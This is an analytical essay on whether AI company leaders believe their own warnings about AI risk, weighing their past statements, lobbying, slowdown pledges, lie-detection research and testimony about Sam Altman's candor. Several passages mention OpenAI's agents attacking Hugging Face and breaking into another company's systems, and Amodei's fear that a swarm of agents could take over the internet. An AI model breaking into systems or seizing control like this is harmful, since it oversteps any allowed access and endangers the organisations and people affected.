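Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He called it humanity's biggest existential threat and suggested that some regulatory oversight might be needed. After an early conference on AI safety, he agreed to donate $10 million to the cause. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, so Alexander isn't quite right that Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time. Musk has said he invested to keep an eye on the technology. Whatever his reason, a small investor in AI had little to gain from such warnings.

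In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and that governments should regulate it. In an email to Musk that May, which became public through their legal dispute, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to get there first. The email helps explain how someone could fear AI and still start an AI company.

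However, it was addressed only to Musk, who was rich and famously afraid of AI. In a 2024 court complaint, Musk alleged that Altman had exploited this fear to win his backing for OpenAI, which Altman and the company deny. Even if the allegation is false, it shows how a warning can be useful to someone before his company exists. The February post is less open to this objection because it was public and came earlier, but Altman was already a prominent investor who may have wanted to work with Musk.

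Amodei's record is the longest. Alexander links to a 62-page debate about strategy, dated 27 October 2013, between Amodei, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. Taking part shows that he thought the subject worth his time, but it doesn't by itself show how dangerous he thought AI would be.

Amodei's views are clearer by July 2017, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee. He said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worked mainly on safety, on a team that was then just him and one colleague, and that he hoped rival organizations could cooperate instead of racing. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Amodei called for much the same thing nine years later. He had left OpenAI in the meantime because, he said in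 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), its leaders weren't taking these issues seriously.

These statements are better evidence than anything the three say today because a non-believer had much less reason to make them then. But people change their minds, particularly when their fortunes depend on it. A regulator who is 90% sure that a leader believed in the danger in 2015 and thinks a quarter of such people have stopped believing since should be only about 68% sure that he has believed in it all along.

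Early statements are also weak evidence of how strong a belief was. Altman ranked AI as the greatest threat to humanity, but the greatest threat could still be an unlikely one. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and someone who puts it at 30% could both have written his post, but they would probably run a company very differently.

### How their conduct compares

Leaders who warn that AI could destroy humanity haven't always welcomed strict rules or avoided adding to the AI race, as one might expect if they believed their warnings. An inconsistency can mean that the leader was insincere, changed his mind or thinks competition leaves him no choice. These explanations fit some cases much better than others.

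In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke those licenses. At another hearing two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be disastrous. He explained that he had learned more about how the world works and had become more afraid of regulation going too far.

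That may be true. His two answers are also less contradictory than they sound, because Cruz asked about a burdensome system and the earlier proposal covered only the most powerful models. But his position had shifted toward lighter rules, as the government's had under the new administration, so someone who was only telling senators what they wanted to hear would have made the same two statements.

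His later statements fit that theory less well. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Altman said that he had never felt an incident of this kind so strongly and that AI development might have to slow down. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI still opposed direct government regulation of AI models at that point and wanted independent industry bodies to check them. By mid-September Altman supported uniform federal safety rules, while Trump was dismissing such warnings. It is reasonable to think Altman really changed his mind, but the attack can't fully explain his new position on regulation, because OpenAI at first kept its old one. OpenAI also had good reason to sound cautious, because its software had recently broken into another company's systems.

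*Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed EU officials in 2022 to weaken a draft of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high-risk", a category that carries heavy duties. OpenAI responded to the report by saying that European policymakers had asked for its comments. Altman could consistently fear a future superintelligence and think GPT-3 harmless, so the lobbying is weak evidence about whether he believes in the danger. It is stronger evidence that his calls for regulation did not extend to every rule that would burden the products he was selling.

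Political spending by the companies and their leaders is also hard to interpret. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and has opposed state AI laws. He has said his donations support policies that advance American innovation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Someone worried about catastrophe might still prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, so Brockman's donations don't prove he is unconcerned. Anthropic's donation fits its warnings more closely, but the skeptics would say it also fits a plan to write the rules.

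In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Nevada corporate records show that he had incorporated X.AI about two weeks before the letter appeared, so he can't have supported a pause, changed his mind and then founded a competitor. Either he wanted rivals to wait while he caught up, or he wanted everyone to stop but didn't expect them to. Musk gave the second explanation that July, saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic and he would try to build it well instead. xAI's first model was weaker than GPT-4, so he kept to the letter's terms, but a new company could hardly have broken them.

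In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments. If he believes that, we would expect him to keep building however frightened of AI he is. But a leader who wasn't frightened at all would also keep building, and could give the same reason. To tell the two apart, it helps to look at what leaders do when caution puts them at a disadvantage.

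### What the calls to slow down cost

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

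Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, which, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out, lets others check what the company does but does not slow it down. Amodei wrote that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. This explains why his position changed, and it isn't obviously convenient, since it implies that the time to slow down is now.

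Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. Musk's endorsement was three words, "Dario is right", and required nothing of him. He may also have gained from a slowdown, which would have given his AI division a chance to catch up. But IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers, and it might need less capacity if it slowed down. It isn't clear which interest is larger.

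The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) cites people familiar with a company meeting earlier that week, who said Altman told employees that OpenAI might slow its development, perhaps together with other laboratories. In a series of posts on 14 September, he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, but that progress should be slower than it could be, as Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reported. His private and public statements matched, which slightly supports his sincerity, though company-wide meetings often leak.

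He also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because doing so would be "ill-advised". A month earlier, OpenAI's finance chief had told staff that a listing could come as early as 2027. If that was already the plan, ruling out 2026 was a small sacrifice.

The statements of 30 November went further. Amodei's second essay proposed a law and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, promised perplexity figures. It also proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and stronger safeguards each time models pass a new threshold. The table lists what the two companies said they had given up, and why a leader who didn't believe in catastrophe might have done the same.

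| Measure | What it gives up | Why a non-believer might do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic delays initial training of its next model by at least six weeks** | Part of a lead over competitors that is usually a few months at most | Better security also protects the model from theft |
| **Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones** | Two weeks of help from its best model | It is an experiment that the company can end |
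| **Anthropic moves dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with over 100 to follow** | Some of their work on more capable models | Customers and regulators also want safer products |
| **OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September** | Time, at what it calls a "real competitive cost" | It had security problems to fix |
| **OpenAI publishes its progress on perplexity** | Commercially sensitive information | Good results would impress investors |
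| **Both companies ask for common rules** | Nothing until the rules exist | The rules would bind competitors too |

The six-week delay is probably the strongest piece of evidence in the table. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that no security incident prompted it, though for now outsiders mostly have only his word for that. If he is right, the delay is stronger evidence of his beliefs than OpenAI's pause is of Altman's, because almost any company would stop to make repairs after a serious breach.

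A delay can be expensive for a company without doing much for safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly understates this effect. In the same model, the 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by about two months.

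Anthropic is also slowing down from a fast pace. According to the Associated Press, the evaluation group METR estimated in an outside review that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Lifland thinks AI companies should pause research and development as soon as possible. Amodei could believe his own warnings and still disagree, because the two also differ on how hard the problem is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Lifland expects that to take many years of slower progress. One would expect a modest sacrifice from someone who thinks the danger is real and that a modest slowdown can deal with it, but also from someone who mainly wants to look careful.

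Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but this doesn't help show whether he believes his own warnings. thezvi objects that Amodei never explains how he would come to realize that AI couldn't be built safely. The promise doesn't require Anthropic to give anything up until something forces it to decide.

The part of the OpenAI document that hurts the company most is also about the past. The September pause is over or will end, and the proposed limit on superintelligence has no number and nobody to enforce it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" and wrote that it was "not a natural position for me" because he loves technological acceleration. That remark presents the proposal as a statement against interest. But a limit that hasn't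 been set can't yet hurt OpenAI, so he deserves little credit for it. He would deserve more if he named a threshold that OpenAI's next model was likely to reach.

### Distrusting the speakers and fearing the technology

A legislator may need to act before anyone can settle what these men believe. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, offered one way to do this two days after Amodei's September essay. In the group's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she said that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say" but should believe them when they say their technology is dangerous.

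Greer's position makes sense because Greer also wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts, researchers and the communities most affected. Without them it would be awkward, since if nothing the leaders say is trustworthy, their warnings aren't either. The survey of researchers and the investigations of the Hugging Face attack are evidence of danger whether or not Altman or any other chief executive is sincere.

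Greer's distrust is most useful in choosing a remedy. She asks for strict regulation that doesn't undermine open models or entrench the largest companies, the harms Ng and Sacks fear. Amodei recommends mandatory testing, but so do independent experts, and a legislator could support it on their advice. The legislator could still ask those experts whether Amodei's version would keep out competitors who pose no comparable danger.

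## What speech and past conduct reveal about honesty

A regulator who can't learn much from what an executive says can learn something from how she says it and how she has behaved before, but less than most people expect. People judging by demeanor detect lies only slightly more often than they would by guessing, and a program that looks for suspicious words in executives' speech flags far more truthful executives than deceptive ones. Past misconduct is a better guide, though still a weak one. A reputation for honesty can be a good reason to trust someone, as long as she expects to keep needing that reputation.

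### Judging by demeanor

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 judges each heard 16 statements of under a minute, half of them lies. Without lie detectors or special training, the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

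These judges labeled 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, so their suspicion had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A regulator who thought an executive was equally likely to be lying or telling the truth, and then decided that she looked shifty, should raise the probability that she was lying from 50% to about 55%.

Bond and DePaulo examined how well individual people detect lies. The best were right about 75% of the time, which was no better than the luckiest guessers would have done, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*. Experienced judges of honesty had no advantage over inexperienced ones.

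Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they have a strong reason to want to be believed. An honest executive at a hostile hearing has such a reason, and so may look dishonest.

The experiments differ from real life in how often people lie. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data, focusing on the usual even split between lies and truths. Suppose instead that one in ten of an executive's statements is a lie. Judges as accurate as those in the experiments would be right about 60% of the time, because they judge true statements more accurately than lies. But 88% of their accusations would be false, and they could be right 90% of the time by believing everything she said.

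Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker. A director who has worked with a chief executive for years might therefore judge his honesty better than a stranger would, or worse if she has come to like him.

### Word patterns in earnings calls

A computer can compare thousands of executives by their words alone. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) used transcripts of the calls in which American companies discuss their quarterly results with investors. Their sample, from September 2003 to May 2007, included 17,150 calls with a chief executive and 16,032 with a finance chief. They then checked which companies had later corrected the accounts discussed on the calls.

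They tried four definitions of a deceptive call. The broadest, which covered 13.6% of the chief executives' calls, required a correction with some sign that it was serious, such as a late filing or a change of auditor. The narrowest, which covered 1.6%, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, to have charged the company or its executives with fraud or material misstatement.

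Larcker and Zakolyukina fitted a statistical model to 19 measures of each executive's speech, mostly counts of different kinds of words, and tested it on calls they hadn't used to fit it. Deceptive chief executives used more phrases like "you know" and "everybody knows", more extremely positive words and fewer anxious ones. An extra 29 phrases of the "everybody knows" kind in a talk of about 2,900 words roughly doubled the odds that the call was deceptive. Given one deceptive and one truthful call, the model ranked the deceptive one as more suspicious 57% to 63% of the time for chief executives, depending on the definition of deception, and 58% to 67% for finance chiefs, compared with 50% for guessing.

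So the model works, but it can't show that a particular executive lied. Under the narrowest definition, when Larcker and Zakolyukina flagged the most suspicious tenth of chief executives' calls, they caught 24.7% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged 9.9% of the rest. Across the whole sample, those rates give approximately these numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive calls** | 68 | 206 | 274 |
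| **Other calls** | 1,674 | 15,202 | 16,876 |
| **All calls** | 1,742 | 15,408 | 17,150 |

Only 68 of the 1,742 calls the model flagged, or 3.9%, were deceptive. The flag's likelihood ratio, about 2.5, is higher than that of human judges of demeanor, but deceptive calls are so rare that most flags are still false alarms. The model classified about 89% of all calls correctly, while labeling every call truthful would have been correct for about 98%.

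An investigator who examined 100 flagged calls would find about four deceptive ones, compared with fewer than two in 100 calls chosen at random, so the model is useful for deciding where to look. It can also add to other evidence. If documents had already led a board to think there was a 20% chance that its chief executive was deceiving investors, a flag would raise that to 38%.

Even these figures depend on Larcker and Zakolyukina's assumption that executives knew their accounts were wrong. A chief executive who sincerely repeated a subordinate's bad numbers would therefore count as deceptive. The method would also miss a liar whose company never corrected its accounts.

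Their method also ignores context and word order. A language model can use both and may do better, but deceptive calls are still rare. A model that caught 80% of them could wrongly flag only about 1.3% of the other calls if half of its flags were to be correct. Executives could also use a language model to remove suspicious phrases from their prepared remarks.

### Sincere overconfidence

Lie detection doesn't help when an executive believes what she is saying but is wrong. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) identified overconfident chief executives by what they did with their own money.

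Companies often pay executives partly in options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, usually for up to ten years. A chief executive's career already depends on the company, so a cautious one will use her options early and sell the shares to spread her risk. Malmendier and Tate reasoned that those who kept holding valuable options were too confident about their company's prospects. In *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), they count a chief executive as overconfident if she ever kept options into their final year when the shares were worth at least 40% more than the option price (for example, $140 for an option to buy at $100). About 20% of chief executives met this test in data from 1980 to 1994, and around 40% in later data.

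These executives invested more when their companies had cash and less when they would have had to sell new shares, because they thought the market undervalued those shares. They also made more acquisitions, and investors reacted worse to those deals. Other research that Malmendier and Tate summarize found that overconfident executives were more likely to misstate earnings unintentionally, which could then give them a reason to do so on purpose. For example, an executive whose sincere forecast was too high may later have a shortfall to hide.

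Chief financial officers also overestimate how much they know. In a ten-year survey, they gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's future return, but the actual return fell inside those ranges only 36% of the time. If an executive tells a regulator she is 80% sure her next model will be safe, the regulator can accept that she means it and still want much better evidence.

Overconfident executives are probably common. Malmendier and Tate cite evidence that overconfident senior managers are more likely to become chief executives, and that their companies tend to be more innovative. A board that wants a bold leader may therefore choose one whose forecasts are sincere but too optimistic.

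Bayat, in *Does CEOs Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence*, argues that it doesn't, because company and market conditions largely determine when executives exercise their options. An executive might also wait to delay taxes, or because she correctly believes that the shares are cheap. Malmendier and Tate considered whether executives who held their options had good private information, and concluded that this didn't explain their results. But when they applied nearly the same test to two different databases, the results had a correlation of only 0.56. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing groups of executives than for judging an individual.

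### What past misconduct predicts

Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. They counted even speeding tickets as part of that record, on the theory that people who break small rules have less regard for rules in general.

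The working-paper version, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2012), compared 109 companies that the SEC had pursued for accounting fraud with 109 similar companies that it had not. Licensed private investigators searched government databases for convictions the executives had received before the frauds began. At the fraud companies, 20% of chief executives had a record, compared with 4.5% at the others. Twelve chief executives at the fraud companies and none at the others had a record of a serious offense, such as drunk driving or domestic violence.

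In a separate comparison, 8% of chief executives at companies that had made honest accounting errors had a record, about the same as the 7% at companies that hadn't made such errors. This fits the theory that a record shows a willingness to break rules, which should predict fraud but not carelessness.

Davidson and colleagues also found that chief executives who owned luxury goods, including cars that cost over $75,000 and boats longer than 25 feet, were no more likely to commit fraud themselves. But their companies had more honest errors and more fraud by other insiders, which the researchers attribute to looser controls. A regulator might therefore have reason to double-check what such an executive says, even if the regulator is sure the executive is honest.

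In these results, a record was about 4.4 times as common among chief executives at the fraud companies as among those at the comparison companies. If 2% of companies were committing fraud, learning that a chief executive had a record would raise the probability of fraud at that company to about 8%, so an accusation based on the record alone would be wrong more than nine times in ten. A clean record would give a board little reassurance, since 80% of the chief executives at the fraud companies had one.

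Davidson and colleagues warn that their sample is small and can't show how large the effect is among companies in general, because half the companies in it are fraud cases. It also includes only frauds that the SEC caught. They tried to account for the possibility that the SEC notices some kinds of executives more than others, but couldn't rule it out. An executive's record also depends partly on where they drive and how strict the local police are.

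Dey (2022) suggested that boards should pay attention to what executives do outside work. If an executive has committed several offenses, a board could reasonably check its financial controls, but it would need other evidence before concluding that the executive is dishonest.

### Reputation as a restraint

*Reputation* is what others expect of a person because of their past conduct. It can keep even an unscrupulous executive honest, because she may lose more from being distrusted later than she gains from lying now.

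Suppose an executive reports to her board every year, and being believed is worth *v* to her each year. This year she could make a one-time gain of *g* by hiding a failed safety test. The directors would believe her this year but later discover the lie and never trust her again. Let δ (delta) be the value she places on a benefit next year as a fraction of its value to her today. If δ is 0.9, for example, next year's benefit is worth 90% as much to her.

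If she stays honest, she keeps a benefit worth δ*v* from next year, δ²*v* from the year after, and so on. These add up to δ/(1 − δ) × *v*, and honesty pays when

> δ/(1 − δ) × *v* ≥ *g*

If *v* is 1 and *g* is 5, an executive with a δ of 0.9 has 9 to lose and will be honest, while one with a δ of 0.8 has only 4 to lose and will deceive the board. The threshold is about 0.83, so two executives who care about the future almost equally can behave in opposite ways.

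The chance of getting caught matters too. If the directors had only an even chance of discovering the lie, the first executive's expected loss would be 4.5 instead of 9, and she, too, would deceive them.

### Building trust in order to spend it

A long record of honesty may mislead people. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. In his models, people can show that they are reliable only by how they act, and they become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even a person with bad motives therefore has a reason to behave well for a while. Sobel also describes when such a person benefits from exploiting the reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who apply such ideas to intelligence sources, note that people in these models typically build trust first and exploit it later.

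In most years, the executive with a δ of 0.8 could gain only 1 by lying to the board, and since she has 4 to lose, she tells the truth. After nine such years, the company develops a model that could determine whether it succeeds or fails, and a lie about the model's safety would gain her 5. She now lies, and the directors believe her because she was honest for nine years.

An executive who would never lie would have the same record. The nine years therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two, and more years of the same kind wouldn't help. The record does rule out some other people, such as someone with a δ of 0.4, who has only 0.67 to lose and would have lied in the first year. To learn what an executive will do when the stakes are high, the board should look for times when she lost a lot by telling the truth, and give less weight to the number of accurate reports she has made.

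### The end-game problem

Reputation restrains people less when they expect little future dealing, which is known as the *end-game problem*. If an executive knows that this is her last year, she has no future trust to lose, so any gain is enough reason to lie. If everyone knows it, the directors won't believe her that year anyway. She then has no trust to protect in the year before, so they shouldn't believe her then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so they shouldn't believe her even in the first.

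In practice, people build reputations even in dealings that will end. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, set out to explain this by adding a small amount of uncertainty about what the players want. If the directors think the executive might be someone who never lies, an early lie harms her again, because it proves that she isn't. However, uncertainty may only postpone the collapse. In *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a model of double agents whose two employers are both unsure of them, the arrangement can last for a while but always breaks down eventually.

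An AI leader might think her reputation will stop mattering because she expects *decisive AI*, meaning AI so powerful that whoever controls it no longer needs anyone's trust. Her δ then combines ordinary patience with the chance that her reputation will still matter next year. The table sets her patience at 0.95 and shows what she would lose by deceiving the board. With *g* still at 5, she is honest only where that loss is at least 5.

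| Chance each year that her reputation stops mattering | δ | Loss if *v* is 1 | Loss if *v* is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 19 | 38 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 9.3 | 18.5 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

When *v* is 1, the restraint fails once the yearly chance exceeds about 12%. Her expectations may also increase *g*, because a lie that helps her company reach decisive AI first could be worth far more to her than a lie about an ordinary product.

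Jacob Coxon wrote that people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If a leader who warns about AI believes this, she has less reason to protect her reputation for the 2030s. So evidence that she sincerely expects AI to transform the world soon is also a reason to rely less on her reputation when judging her other claims, such as that her company's safety tests are adequate.

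The argument is weaker than it looks, because trust may be most valuable just before decisive AI arrives, when the leader will need investors to pay for computers, governments to let her use them and talented staff to stay. If these needs raise *v* from 1 to 2, the table shows that she will be honest even with a 20% chance each year that her reputation stops mattering.

Her past might also still matter after decisive AI arrives. Courts could punish her, and a government that took control of the technology might remember who had lied to it. If she puts the chance of decisive AI at 20% a year but thinks her reputation would still matter in half of those cases, the relevant row is 10%, and she has enough to lose. Similarly, someone who says AI will change everything in two years but privately thinks it could take ten has more reason to be careful than if she were sure of two.

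Many of her colleagues may expect to need their reputations for decades, and some would have to support the lie or keep quiet about it. The formula also counts only what she gains from being believed. An executive who thinks lying is wrong, or who is frightened enough of AI to want her board to know about a failed test, may still tell the truth in her last year.

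## The dispute over Sam Altman's candor

Sam Altman probably told people at OpenAI some things that weren't true, especially about safety reviews, and a director would have good reason to check what he says. But the evidence leaves open whether he meant to deceive anyone, and it reveals little about whether he believes his own warnings about AI.

Much of this evidence became public in spring 2026. In April, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* in The New Yorker, drawing on memos that OpenAI staff had compiled about Altman. They described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Musk's lawsuit went to trial later that month, and Altman's former colleagues repeated several of the complaints under oath.

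### What the directors say Altman didn't tell them

Helen Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, later supported her account in sworn testimony. Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

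Altman replied to Toner at a UN summit in Geneva in May 2024, saying he disagreed with her recollection. He said that ChatGPT had been a low-key research preview built on a model that had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans.

Both accounts could be true. Altman might have discussed release plans in general but not told the directors about this release because he expected it to be minor. That could still be a failure of candor, even if he didn't lie. Board minutes and emails from late 2022 would probably settle the question.

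Toner also said that Altman never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Regulatory filings confirm that the fund was in his name until 2024, but the claim that he hid this from the board depends on the directors' accounts. OpenAI said that it had set the fund up this way to get started quickly, that it always meant the arrangement to be temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund.

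At the trial, Musk's lawyer challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman acknowledged an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, according to Tech Brew. His statement was false if "equity" includes a share held through someone else's fund. Even if it was true, it was not candid if the senators would have wanted to know about the stake, which depends partly on how large it was.

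Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also pointed to OpenAI's dealings with Stripe, Cerebras and Helion, three companies in which Altman has invested. These dealings are potential conflicts of interest, but a chief executive can be honest about such conflicts.

The directors' most serious complaint is about safety. Toner has said that Altman overstated how many GPT-4 enhancements a safety committee had approved, and that he gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes more than once.

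Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco reported in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’* that Altman testified there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". He denied intending to deceive the directors, which is compatible with having told them something inaccurate.

### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman complained to colleagues that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner said on the podcast that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. In Keach Hagey's account, he told Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, that Tasha McCauley thought Toner had to leave the board. McCauley said she had never said that.

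Sutskever, another director, also objected to the paper. He gave a sworn deposition in Musk's case in October 2025, which a forum user later posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He testified that he thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had talked with Altman about asking Toner to leave, and had supported the idea at least once, but he didn't remember the specifics of the conversation.

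Altman had an arguable reason to want Toner gone, whether or not he misquoted McCauley. In December 2023, someone familiar with his view told Charles Duhigg of The New Yorker that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board. The source was anonymous, so this denial carries less weight than a sworn one would.

If Hagey's account is right, this may be the hardest of the directors' complaints to explain as a mistake, because people rarely imagine that one colleague has called for another's removal. But McCauley might have criticized the paper, and Altman might have exaggerated what she said. Without a written record, a reader's judgment depends mostly on whether they believe McCauley or Altman.

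### Mira Murati and the safety review

The strongest piece of evidence is Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the deployment safety board. She was describing her own conversation with him, and Futurism's *Under Oath* notes that she testified under threat of perjury. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to a Reuters report quoted by Lenz. She said she had checked with the lawyer concerned and confirmed that his account differed from Altman's.

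Sutskever's 2023 memo to the directors had a section called "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", with screenshots that Murati had given him. Jason is Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and the model at issue was GPT-4 Turbo. Murati must therefore have made the complaint while she still worked for Altman, before she had a competing company to promote.

Her testimony is good evidence that what Altman told her was false, but weaker evidence that he knew it was. He could have misunderstood Kwon, or remembered a tentative remark as a decision. What Kwon and Altman wrote to each other beforehand would help distinguish these mistakes from a lie.

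Murati also raised a wider concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said he was at times deceptive, Khaleej Times reported.

### The Sutskever memos

Farrow and Marantz describe about 70 pages of memos by Sutskever, containing internal messages, personnel documents and his own commentary. In his deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Greg Brockman, which may account for the remaining pages. The first page of the Altman memo accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

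Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever had collected evidence for about a year. According to the deposition, which differs slightly, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. But he put the memo together after the independent directors asked for screenshots to support what he had already told them.

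OpenAI's lawyer then asked Sutskever how he knew what he had written. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo said that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has said publicly that it didn't fire Altman but asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

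Sutskever also hadn't asked Kwon about the safety review, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it. The memo suggested that the directors speak to several employees, but he didn't know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He added that he had learned no facts that changed his view.

Some of what he called lying was ambiguous. For example, he said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run. If Altman was describing decisions he had already made, at least one of the accounts was false. If he was describing his intentions, he might have changed his mind between conversations, or let each man hear what he wanted in order to avoid an argument.

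Sutskever sent the memo by a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". His fear may have been reasonable, but the secrecy meant nobody heard Altman's side of these episodes before the board acted.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company could lose shares they had already earned. Altman replied publicly the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause allowing this should never have been in its documents. He wrote that he was embarrassed and that he "did not know this was happening" but should have.

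Piper then published corporate documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. Altman's signature was on them. OpenAI apologized, dropped the clause and told former employees that it would not hold them to the promise.

Altman's signature shows that he could have known about the clause, but it is weak evidence that he did. Chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers, and he would probably have signed these documents whether or not he had read the clause. Emails in which he discussed it, or testimony from a lawyer who explained it to him, would be much stronger evidence.

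Even if his answer was honest, employees had reason to be angry. The clause threatened to take away what was, for some, most of their wealth, and Altman was responsible for it even if he did not know it existed.

### Altman's defense

Altman gave his fullest sworn answer in May 2026, when he testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Asked whether he had misled people in business, he said "I do not think so", according to DW. He also told the jury that it should believe his testimony.

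Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he always told the truth. In Daily Journal's summary, Altman said that he typically does but has told the occasional lie. Courthouse News quotes him as saying, "I am sure there is some time in my life I have not." This is a minor admission, because almost anyone under oath would have to say the same.

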